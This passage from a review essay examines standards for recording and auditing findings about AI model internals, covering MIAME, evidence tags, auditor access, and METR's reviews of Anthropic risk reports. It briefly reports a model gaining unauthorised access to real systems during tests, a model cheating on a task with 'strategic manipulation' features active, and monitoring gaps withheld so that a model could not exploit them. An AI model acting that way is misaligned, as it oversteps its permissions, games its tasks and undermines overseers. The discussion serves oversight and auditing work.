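| Does it test what would prove the claim wrong? | None did; 3 did so partly | Total not given | 0.52 |
| Does it use a performance measure in place of an assumption? | 5 did, and 3 did so partly | 19 or 26, depending on how disagreements were settled | 0.43 |

The larger audit is weaker than it looks because its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year. An abstract can't contain a section on assumptions, so the result of zero out of 30 was almost inevitable. The smaller audit covered the main text, but it had only one coder and the papers were not a random sample. Lin and Liu acknowledge these limits and do not claim to estimate how common the problem is.

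They interpret the low agreement on assumptions as support for their case, because it suggests that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear. The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on the counts, because a reader can't judge a causal claim without knowing what it assumes.

Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the method that supports it, number the assumptions, test each one or state what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. A record could hold each assumption as a separate entry with its own test. Stander and colleagues might then have listed the assumption that a network without cosets would react differently, which Wu and colleagues later showed to be false.

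### Evidence tags for model findings

Findings about models have no standard evidence tags like the codes in the Gene Ontology. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates several kinds of conclusion that researchers often confuse, and a set of tags could follow these distinctions.

| Tag | What the evidence establishes | Possible evidence for the Texas step |
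|---|---|---|
| Represented | The information is present | A probe detects Texas at "Dallas" |
| Used | The output depends on it | Suppressing the Texas features makes "Austin" less likely |
| Role | The component does what the claim says it does | Replacing Texas with California produces "Sacramento" |
| Organised | The parts depend on each other as claimed | Suppressing the Dallas features weakens the Texas features, and then "Austin" |
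| Stable | The result holds under other conditions | The same test works with other cities and random seeds |

The difference between "used" and "role" is easy to miss. Hu and colleagues describe how suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so the experiment exaggerates what the silenced region does. In language models, removing an attention head can instead understate its contribution, because later layers sometimes compensate for the missing head.

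Suppressing the Texas features might remove "Austin" just by disturbing the model. Swapping in the California features and getting "Sacramento" is harder to explain that way, so the swap should have a different tag from the suppression. A second tag could record whether a person has reviewed the result.

### MIAME as a test of minimum reporting

Biologists have already tested whether required fields make results easier to check. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, and the result depends on how researchers prepare the samples and process the data. In 2001 the Microarray Gene Expression Data Society published Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME). It requires six things:

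- the raw data
- the processed data behind the conclusions
- a description of each sample
- the design of the experiment, including which data came from which sample
- a description of the array
- the laboratory and data processing methods

MIAME specifies only the content. *MiMiR*, which describes a microarray database, explains that the society provided the file format and the controlled vocabulary separately.

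Journals enforced the standard. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* reports that the society persuaded *Nature*, *The Lancet* and *Cell* to require MIAME in 2002. The *Nature* journals also required authors to deposit their data in a public repository before submitting a paper, according to *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?* Other journals were more lenient. In *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data*, Oliver (2003) announced that *Comparative and Functional Genomics* would require MIAME except when researchers used an array only to select a few genes for closer study. The journal was less strict about depositing data. In 2004, the society was still asking all journals to make deposit a condition of publication, in Ball, Brazma and colleagues' *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories*.

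The MIAME standard succeeded by the usual measures. In *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)*, Brazma (2009) reports that most scientific journals had adopted it, the main repositories supported it, and researchers in other fields had copied it.

The results were still hard to repeat. *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (2009) describes an attempt to redo one table or figure from each of 18 articles that *Nature Genetics* published in 2005 and 2006, after the *Nature* journals introduced their rule. Two teams of analysts worked on each table or figure.

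| Outcome | Articles |
|---|---|
| Reproduced in principle | 2 |
| Reproduced partly, or with discrepancies | 6 |
| Not reproduced | 10 |

The main reason for failure was that the data were unavailable. Differences in the numbers came mostly from incomplete descriptions of the data or the processing. MIAME already requires both the data and these descriptions, so the problem was compliance. The study is small, and without a comparison from before 2002 it can't show whether MIAME helped. It does show that a journal can adopt a standard and still publish papers that don't meet it.

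Other problems involve information that the required fields don't cover. *An assessment of recently published gene expression data analyses* (Jafari and Azuaje, 2006) examined 293 papers and found that they did not report how the researchers had chosen their sample size. *Comparative meta-analysis of transcriptomic studies in spinal muscular atrophy* points out that the guidelines cover methods but don't specify which results to present or in what form. Some of the studies it analyzed did not list the affected genes with the size of each effect. A standard for model findings should therefore specify how to report results as well as methods. A program should also check that every data link works before a repository accepts the record.

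### Necessity and sufficiency scores

Two numbers can summarise an intervention on a group of features. In the earlier invented example, the measure is the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento". It is 4 on the clean Dallas prompt and −3 on the corrupted Oakland prompt.

The necessity score is the share of the difference that disappears when the group gets its Oakland values on the Dallas prompt:

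necessity = (clean − clean with Oakland values) / (clean − corrupted)

The sufficiency score is the share that appears when the group gets its Dallas values on the Oakland prompt:

sufficiency = (corrupted with Dallas values − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the first swap lowers the measure from 4 to −1.6, necessity is 5.6/7, or 0.8. If the second swap raises it from −3 to 1.9, sufficiency is 4.9/7, or 0.7. These swaps let the rest of the model change in response, unlike the faithfulness test for circuits.

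Sufficiency and necessity scores can differ widely. If a model has two routes to the answer "Austin" and either is enough, each route has high sufficiency but low necessity. If the model needs both routes, each has low sufficiency but high necessity. Both scores also depend on the replacement values, so their record should include the same details as that of any other ablation.

The record should include the output scores for each answer as well as the summary. Lan and colleagues give an invented example of a medical model in which several components seem to make the label "urgent" more probable. When auditors compare the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, they find that some of the components have no effect or the opposite effect. They can find this only if the record includes both scores.

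### A full record for the Dallas example

The published swap from Texas to California and the public Dallas graph seem to use different sets of transcoders, so they can't simply be combined in one record. The record below uses the graph's set, with invented experiments. A dagger (†) marks each invented value.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On this prompt, features for the state at the city's position carry most of the city's effect on the choice between "Austin" and "Sacramento" |
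| Model | google/gemma-2-2b, commit 3c91…†, run at 16 bits† |
| Address | Token position 9, counting the beginning marker as 0; MLP outputs; six Texas features in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20 (number 15589 in layer 20); five California features† |
| Dictionary | Per-layer transcoders with 16,384 features a layer; file hash a07e…† |
| Data | "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is"; the same sentence with Oakland; 40 similar pairs of prompts†; link to the stored activations† |
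| Label | "Texas"; written by a person†; describes inputs†; precision 0.93 and recall 0.71† |
| Graph | Link to the public file; pruning threshold 0.6; replacement score 0.62† |
| Measure | Output score for "Austin" minus output score for "Sacramento"; higher favours "Austin" |
| Interventions | Oakland values on the Dallas prompt: 4.0 to −1.6†; Dallas values on the Oakland prompt: −3.0 to 1.9† |
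| Scores | Necessity 0.80†; sufficiency 0.70† |
| Controls | Eleven random features of similar strength: necessity 0.03† |
| Seeds | Transcoders trained with two other random seeds: necessity 0.77 and 0.59† |
| Failed tests | Necessity below 0.3 for 9 of the 40 other pairs† |
| Evidence tag | Role; reviewed by a person† |
| Assumption 1 | The swap does not open an unused route; partly tested by the random features† |
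| Assumption 2 | The transcoders capture all the information about the state; not tested† |
| Assumption 3 | The measure reflects the choice of state; tested by comparing the scores of all 50 capitals† |
| Depends on | The records for the label, the graph and the transcoders† |

A program could check much of this. It could recalculate both scores from the interventions, confirm that position 9 holds "Dallas", and compare the hashes with the files. With access to the model, it could also rerun the swaps.

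Other entries need a person's judgement. The nine pairs may have failed because the model sometimes goes straight from a city to the state capital, like the shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or because the researchers chose the wrong features for those states. Either way, the evidence supports the claim only for the prompt it names. The Texas features have a recall of only 0.71, so they could also be inactive on another prompt that involves Texas. The tag is "role" rather than "organised" because nobody has tested the links between groups.

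### When a complete form gives false assurance

Critics object that a complete form can make a weak claim look well supported. In the coset paper, for example, Stander and colleagues trained over 200 networks and ran ablations and interventions that came out as predicted, so they could have filled in most of these fields. A reader who counted completed fields would have trusted the explanation more than it deserved. Authors could also learn to fill in the fields without thinking, copying a standard list of assumptions from one paper to the next.

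Lan and colleagues support guidelines for auditing studies, but warn that these can create a "false sense of rigor" and want auditors to treat them as one consideration among many. They think passing an audit makes a study more credible but doesn't prove it right. They also want the requirements to stay minimal and open to revision, so that researchers can drop the ones that don't help.

Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should be told how to distinguish token assumptions from real ones, which come with a test that could prove them wrong. They also provide templates for authors to copy into their papers, which might encourage the token assumptions they want reviewers to catch.

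Their reply assumes that reviewers have the time and skill to check what is written on the form. MIAME gives reason to doubt this. The *Nature* journals required authors to deposit their data, but *Nature Genetics* still published articles whose data the analysts could not get. Checking that a file exists takes far less expertise than judging whether an assumption is plausible.

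## Passing findings between laboratories and auditors

Researchers found a Texas step in both Gemma-2-2B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but outsiders can repeat the experiment only on Gemma, because anyone can download its weights. Haiku's weights are on Anthropic's servers. With a full record of the Haiku finding, a reader could see what Anthropic measured, but would have to trust that the numbers came from Haiku and that the prompts were typical.

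### Four levels of checking

An auditor may get more access than other readers if the developer agrees. The table lists four levels of access, from least to most.

| Level | What the auditor can check | What could still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Whether the argument is consistent and has obvious gaps | Invented numbers, missing tests, hand-picked examples |
| Inspecting stored activations and graphs | Every calculation that starts from the files | Files from another model version, missing prompts |
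| Submitting experiments to a hosted model | New prompts and new interventions | A different model behind the service, blocked layers |
| Loading the weights | Everything that a program can compute from them | Weights that differ from those in use, undisclosed versions |

A report can mislead without saying anything false. In the hypothetical record for the Dallas example, the swap failed for 9 of 40 similar pairs of prompts. A developer could describe one of the 31 successes in detail and leave out the failures. The developer could also fabricate the result, since a reader has nothing to compare it with.

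Stored files make findings harder to fabricate. The auditor can recalculate feature strengths from the activations and the dictionary, rescore the labels, and confirm that the summary scores follow from the output probabilities. Fabricated activations would have to pass all of these checks. But activations from an earlier version of the model would also pass, and the auditor couldn't tell from the files whether the developer had left out unsuccessful prompts. To guard against such omissions, the developer could give the auditor a list of the prompts before running the experiments.

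Omissions can also be accidental. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company reported three incidents. Later, while assembling files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity. An auditor who had received only the first search's results could not have known that anything was missing.

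With a hosted model, the auditor can choose the prompts. If the swap fails on 9 of every 40 prompts, the probability that ten new ones include at least one failure is

1 − (31/40)¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

A common failure is therefore hard to hide, but a failure on 1 prompt in 100 would appear in a set of ten prompts only about 10% of the time. The developer could also run a different model behind the service, or block access to the layers with inconvenient results. The auditor could compare the hosted model's answers with those of the public product, but two versions of a model can answer most prompts identically and still differ internally.

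An auditor who can load the weights can repeat every experiment and train new dictionaries with other random seeds. Someone with access to the developer's servers would still have to compare hashes to confirm that customers use the same weights. The auditor also can't tell from the weights what the developer trained them on or which other versions exist. Auditors can cherry-pick too, for example by publishing only the most alarming features they find, so their experiments also need records.

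### Sending an experiment instead of a model

NDIF already lets outside researchers submit experiments to large open models. The researcher writes an experiment with the NNsight library and sends it to NDIF as an "intervention graph" (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). NDIF then runs the experiment on a preloaded model.

They start from the model's own computation graph, which has two kinds of node: values, such as an activation, and operations, such as multiplying by a matrix. Links run only from a value to an operation or from an operation to a value. An intervention adds a small graph of the researcher's own:

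I = (V′, A′, E′, G, S)

V′ is the set of new values, A′ the new operations and E′ the links between them. G contains the getters, which carry a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations. S contains the setters, which carry a value from the researcher's graph back into the model. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so a researcher can't, for example, use a value from layer 20 to change layer 16 in the same run, because the value in layer 20 depends on layer 16.

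In the published example, the model is Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt is "The truth is the". The graph has these steps:

1. A getter takes the values entering the last matrix of the MLP in layer 16.
2. An operation selects neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 at the last token.
3. A setter changes all three to 10.
4. Another getter takes the model's output, and a save operation marks it for return.

With this change, the model continues the sentence with "lie". Only the values marked for saving go back to the researcher.

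Because the graph is separate from the model, researchers can store it, keep track of its versions and run it again elsewhere. A record could therefore contain the experiment itself as well as a description of it. For the Dallas swap, the graph would specify the positions, the features and their new strengths, and an auditor could replace Dallas with Houston without changing anything else. The researcher also doesn't have to load a large model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues calculate that 60.6% of the interpretability papers in their survey since February 2023 used models that score below 40% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although much better open models existed.

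### What private weights would require

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed NDIF for open weights, so it doesn't need to keep them secret. An unrestricted service for a private model would give the weights away. According to the project's web page, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give users access to model parameters as well as activations. Blocking direct access would not be enough. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a secret matrix W. An auditor who can set x and read the result can put a 1 in position j and zeros everywhere else:

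Wx = column j of W

If x has 2,304 numbers, as in Gemma-2-2B, then 2,304 such inputs recover the whole matrix.

A developer offering such a service would have to limit what the service returns. The Dallas test needs only eight numbers, the scores for "Austin" and "Sacramento" in each of four runs (the Dallas prompt, the Oakland prompt and a swap on each). A service that returned only output scores and the strengths of named features would allow this test and leak far less about the weights, although the developer would still have to limit the number of experiments.

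It would also need several things that a record of an open model gets more easily:

- names for the places in the model, which could be standard ones like nnterp's, so that the developer doesn't have to reveal its own code
- a dictionary on the same server, because an auditor can't train one without reading large numbers of activations
- a hash of the weights with every result, confirmed by someone whom both sides trust
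- a log of every experiment, with a copy for each side, so that neither can quietly drop a result

The limits conflict with one of NNsight's main aims, to let researchers express any experiment they could run on their own computers. An auditor who can request only approved operations can test the developer's account of a circuit but may not be able to look for a different one, and could not, for example, train a new dictionary. A developer might also insist on a separate copy of the model for each auditor, which would lose the savings NDIF gets from letting many users share one copy.

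With a hosted service, the developer would learn what the auditor is looking for. That matters less if the developer has already submitted its claims and can't change them after seeing the experiments.

### What developers publish about internals

The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku on Neuronpedia are the most structured evidence about a closed model in this reference. Programs can read them, but Anthropic selected the prompts, and nobody outside the company can generate more.

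Developers also report on new models in system cards and risk reports, which they write for people rather than programs. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-written summary of a METR assessment, cites a finding from an Anthropic system card that features labeled "strategic manipulation" were active while a model cheated on a task. This second-hand account is weak evidence of what the card contains, but it illustrates how much a reader would need to know to judge such a finding. The label might be too broad, or the features might be just as active when the model works honestly. Sharing the passages on which the label was based and the features' strength on ordinary tasks would help settle both questions without revealing the model's weights.

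Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is longer and more formal. Its case about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. Claim 3.4, for instance, is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given the company's alignment assessment. None of the eight main claims is specifically about internals, so findings about features or circuits could serve only as evidence for broader conclusions. The numbering would make it easy to link a claim to its supporting records.

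### Evidence that readers did not see

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are the best illustration of how much public and private evidence can differ. The reviews concern risk in general rather than circuits, but a reader of a claim about a circuit in a closed model also sees only the public evidence.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader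 of the public report could have followed the whole argument about monitoring and still overestimated how good the monitoring was.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their statement makes the review more credible, but readers still can't see the examples that Anthropic removed from the report under review.

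The same risk report covers how much AI speeds up the company's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares its public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Both versions can be honest, since Anthropic thought its estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But the public version left out how close the estimate was to the limit of 2. A field for the estimate and its range, rather than only for the conclusion, would have shown this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that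 catastrophic risks were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Auditors who get more access cannot necessarily publish more. Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what they saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic also dropped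 a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Auditors who depend on a company for access have a reason to be lenient. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. METR has criticised Anthropic anyway. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report, concludes: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The reviewers had seen unpublished material for that review too.

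METR addresses the problem by publishing a redaction statement with each assessment, saying whether the company removed anything and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to the conclusions. The November assessment also has a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss.

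A blank field in a public record of a finding about model internals is ambiguous, because the developer might not have run the test or might have run it and kept the result secret. The Gene Ontology has a code for "no data" that resolves a similar ambiguity about genes without annotations. For a closed model, the record could mark each missing value as not tested, withheld from the public, or withheld from the auditor as well. The last two would need a reason and the name of whoever decided to withhold the value.

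In Planned Obsolescence's *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that outside scientists should be able to read evaluators' evidence and reach their own view. They may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Access to the evidence would also show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible, and notes that METR did not publish its prompts or code for one of its investigations.

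Cotra also argues that auditors should concentrate on producing new evidence, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to cleanly confirm or disprove. A claim about a circuit is much easier to test if it gives a measured effect on a specified prompt. But confirming many such claims would not establish that a model is safe, and an auditor with limited time might learn more from an experiment that the developer never thought of.

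### Reasons for withholding a record

According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold trade secrets that might help its competitors move faster. Records of model internals could contain such secrets. An address reveals the number of layers, the length of an activation reveals the model's width, and a transcoder's configuration may reveal what text the developer used. A graph can also suggest how a model performs a task that rival models can't.

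Secrecy also harms safety. Cotra points out that companies learn about each other's methods mainly from what they publish, because legal and social barriers make private exchange difficult. A company may remove from what it publishes the details that would help a competitor copy a good monitoring system.

A developer could publish the hash, the number of prompts tested, the number that failed, and the evidence tag, because none of these reveals the weights. It could share the remaining fields privately with an auditor.

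Privacy is a particular problem for example passages. The text that activates a feature most strongly is often the best evidence for its label, but text from real conversations may be private. A feature for medical complaints, for example, may be most active on a patient's account of an illness. Collecting such passages can create a risk even if nobody publishes them. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) warn in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* that documentation work can copy sensitive data to places with weaker access controls. Researchers could find new examples in public text instead, though these might miss what the feature does in real conversations. If they use public examples, the record should identify the source of both the label and the examples.

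The third reason is misuse. A direction that suppresses a model's refusals is useful to anyone who can change the model's activations. Anyone can do this with an open model, but only people with access to the weights or a hosted service can do it with a closed one. For closed models, records of monitoring are riskier than such a direction, because an attacker, or a model, could use a list of the monitoring's gaps without touching the weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, Anthropic left some weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public version to keep them out of search indexes and training data. That is a reasonable precaution, but it also removes from the public version the evidence that changed METR's view. Sharing such examples with auditors is probably the best compromise, as long as the public record states that they exist and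 how they affected the conclusion.

### Laws and official standards

Laws and standards mostly ask developers for documentation, and none of those below prescribes a file format for findings about model internals.

For high-risk systems, Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act requires documentation of "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". A developer can describe a system's design, training and purpose without examining the trained model's internals. For general-purpose models, Article 92 lets the European Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This could extend to activations, but the Act leaves the technical means open. An API that returns only answers would give an inspector very different evidence from one that also provides access to activations, as NDIF does.

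Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, developers of the most capable models should involve independent evaluators. The code also provides a documentation form, which covers topics such as architecture and training but has no section for circuits or features.

American states have concentrated on safety practices. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers can meet these duties without evidence about model internals. An Illinois auditor might still want such evidence, for example if a developer's safety case relied on a probe that detects deception. The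 auditor would then have to agree on the form of the evidence with each developer separately.

ISO and IEC's technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, describes aims and methods for explaining models and their outputs, but it does not define a schema for exchanging results.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the most detailed official templates in July 2026, in a draft by Amironesei and Dunietz. Using them is voluntary, and they cover public documentation of models and data sets. Only one of the model template's eight main fields is mandatory. It must let readers check that the model they have is "the one described by the documentation artifact". A commit hash would meet this requirement for an open model, and a published hash of the weights could do so for a closed one. The fields for design, training and evaluation are optional. None of the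 eight is specifically for findings about internals, but the evaluation field could hold them.

Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to provide "both machine-readable and human-readable artifacts", but they leave the format open and accept PDFs, JSON files and web pages. Text that doesn't fit a structure can go into a broad field. They tell authors to leave out private and proprietary information, and they expect companies to give regulators or partners fuller documents than they give the public. The template doesn't require a company to list what it left out.

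Anyone can extend the templates by writing a profile, which adds fields or makes optional ones mandatory for a particular use. A profile cannot contradict the template or make it less strict. Interpretability researchers could write one for findings about internals, with required fields for the address, the dictionary, the interventions and any withheld values, without waiting for NIST to add them. NIST accepted comments until 16 September 2026 and plans to submit the final version to the American committee that takes part in ISO and IEC's work on AI. If that committee proposes the text and the international committee accepts it, it will go through the usual negotiations, in which NIST expects to be "just one voice among many".

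## Whether to standardise now, and who would maintain it

Interpretability researchers could start writing a profile of the NIST template now, but it is less clear whether they should, because a data field that is useful today may describe a technique that nobody uses in two years.

### Reasons to wait

Methods change quickly. According to Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, the site introduced attribution graphs in June 2025, a tool for monitoring a model's character in January 2026, natural language autoencoders in May and the Jacobian lens, another way to examine activations, in July. If a committee had started writing a schema for sparse autoencoders in early 2025 and taken as long as NWB's two-year redesign, the schema would still be unfinished.

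New kinds of model can also break a schema's assumptions. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe a model that OpenAI trained to write Python code. Both positive and negative activations have meanings in this model. One neuron's strongest positive activations are on the keyword "for", and its strongest negative ones are on the function "sorted". A schema based on sparse autoencoders, whose feature strengths are never negative, might allow only one label for that neuron.

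Even "the residual stream after layer 17" could refer to more than one place in a model with several residual streams. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presents interp-engine, software for reading and changing activations that also works on such models.

Researchers also have no agreed definition of a mechanism, so laboratories would struggle to agree on what a record of one must include. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call the current understanding of neural networks "primitive". The Gene Ontology's editors had decades of genetics to draw on and still had to remove thousands of terms. Early categories can also influence research, because people tend to look for the things they are asked to record.

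Requirements are hardest on people without support staff. Lin and colleagues describe a program for replicating interpretability papers, made by Zach Goldfine while still learning the subject through a training course. Goldfine used it on six open models for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts. A form with file hashes and numbered assumptions might have discouraged a beginner from sharing the results, but a large company could assign an employee to fill it in.

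### Reasons to start

Some parts of a finding have hardly changed since before researchers used sparse autoencoders on language models. OpenAI's *Microscope*, the 2020 announcement of a website about image models, gives the example of a researcher claiming that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector (units 373 and 237 in layer 4b). Like the Dallas graph, this claim consists of addresses, labels and connections. OpenAI also hoped that links to individual neurons would prevent confusion over which of five versions of InceptionV1 a researcher meant. A schema written then for models, addresses and connections would still be useful.

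Researchers can also standardise measurements without a theory of what they mean. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and activation in a network, which is rare in a fast-moving science.

Optional fields can accommodate some new methods. For example, older graph files remained valid when Neuronpedia added attention nodes to its graphs in April 2026. New methods can also make old records more useful. Neuronpedia found that a natural language autoencoder can sometimes label a sparse autoencoder's feature when given the feature's direction in place of an activation, so anyone who stored the direction can now try this.

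Waiting to standardise also risks losing replications and corrections, because many exist only in chat servers and forum threads that someone could delete. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan and colleagues agree that a new field should begin without rules, but think this one now has enough experience to start setting standards.

### How much it would cost to wait

People who want to wait can reasonably reply to the last point that AI is making it cheaper to organise old results. According to Lin and colleagues, building an interpretability tool or starting a research project often takes only a few dollars and a good prompt. For an open model, an AI agent could even rerun an experiment instead of deciphering an old file, whereas neuroscientists can't rerun an experiment on an animal that has died.

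But the agent still needs the exact model, dictionary and prompt, and if a company has withdrawn a hosted model, nobody outside the company can rerun experiments on it. These details are easiest to save during the experiment, when the software already has them in memory. A library that saved them automatically would also answer the objection about small groups, because a beginner would have nothing to fill in.

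The case for waiting is much stronger for labels, types of mechanism and evidence tags. Optional fields leave disagreements about these unresolved, because each laboratory can record its own answer, and the answers may be as hard to compare as the trial tables in NWB. It therefore makes sense to standardise now what the software can record automatically, along with interventions and their results, and to leave the vocabulary for interpretations optional until several groups have tried it.

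### Every Eval Ever

Researchers who test what AI models can do have already tried a shared standard for recording results. Their field changes as fast as research on model internals, and their results were just as scattered. For example, the model LLaMA 65B has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU because two groups ran the test with different software. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared schema for such results and a public collection of them. The project began in February 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*.

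Each evaluation run has one JSON file.

| Part of the file | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Schema version, identifier, date of the record | Date of the evaluation |
| Source | Where the result came from and who provided it | Further details |
| Software | Name and version | Further details |
| Model | Name and developer | The service or program that ran it |
| Each result | Test name, data source, meaning of the metric, score | Settings such as temperature, uncertainty |
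| Individual answers | Nothing | A second file with prompts, answers and scores |

Batzner and colleagues consulted about 150 researchers. They included a field in their schema only if at least one source already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others could report it too. Other information goes into open-ended slots called "additional_details". Drupal, a project that makes website software, has adopted the schema for its own AI tests and puts its extra metadata in these slots.

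The team wrote converters for three popular evaluation programs, and volunteers added 15 more, mostly for public leaderboards. By 4 May 2026, the collection had more than 200,000 results from 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning these evaluations would cost about $221,000 at mid-range prices.

This growth is less impressive as evidence of adoption because about 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and another 12% came from Hugging Face. A few large imports can fill a collection quickly even if most laboratories never use its format.

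Importing the results also could not fill in details that the original sources had left out. Every record names the model. On average across the 31 formats, 96% of records link to the source of the test, but only 27% identify the service that ran the model, and 23% give the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. When every result counts equally, about 98% don't identify the service. *Evaluation Cards*, which describes a tool for monitoring evaluation reports, also found systematic gaps across 101,843 results.

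Inconsistent model names are another weakness. The collection's list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. It also splits Gemini 2.5 Pro in two because of a hyphen, so the total of 22,235 models probably counts some more than once. The project has a naming convention, but a validator can't enforce it without a list of approved names.

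The schema has already helped researchers find errors. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests and compared each answer with the published one. In one test, which asks whether two product descriptions match, both sets of results had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers but no questions in common, because a software update had changed the order of the data from which the test drew its questions. A program that matched the results by number would have compared answers to different questions. The schema avoids this by including a hash of each question and its correct answer. Records of model internals should include a hash of the prompt for the same reason.

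In another test, the published answers from one model were all blank, and the records didn't show why. The researchers had to examine the original program's files to find the cause. Every answer began with a line break, which the program had treated as the end of the answer.

Every Eval Ever shows that a small team can agree on a minimal schema and convert a lot of public data within months. Circuits would be harder to convert because many exist only as diagrams and prose, whereas leaderboards are already tables of models and scores.

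### How a format spreads

A popular tool's output format can become a standard. This is already happening with Neuronpedia, as outside programmers write software for "Neuronpedia-compatible" graphs even though no committee has approved the format. Interp-engine's addresses, which include 34 standard names for places in a model, could become a standard in the same way. Lin reports checking its output on more than 50 models against other software, which exposed errors in some of that software.

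Tools spread quickly because they save people work, but their formats reflect what the tools do. Neuronpedia displays graphs, so its format leaves out intervention results. A new tool can also add to the confusion, as interp-engine does by adding its own set of names to at least five existing ones. Neuronpedia and SAELens belong to the same organisation, so one small team controls the main website for features, a leading library for dictionaries and now an engine for activations. The team can easily coordinate changes, but outsiders have no formal say. Every Eval Ever, by contrast, has a public process for major changes. Its maintainers try to reach consensus, and if they can't, they decide by majority and record the objections.

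A funded infrastructure project can pay for work that tool builders tend to postpone, such as documentation and support for old files. The brain atlas, NWB and the Gene Ontology all depended on millions of dollars of such funding. For AI models, NDIF is the closest equivalent, but its INIF format is still at version 0.0.1. Funding doesn't guarantee a usable format, as NWB's first version showed.

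Journals, archives and auditors can also require a format. MIAME spread quickly this way, although journals that required it still published papers that did not comply. In AI, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should release every individual answer in a standard form. It presents OpenEval, an archive of 10 million answers with its own schema. Anyone imposing a requirement now would have to choose between that schema and Every Eval Ever, or accept both.

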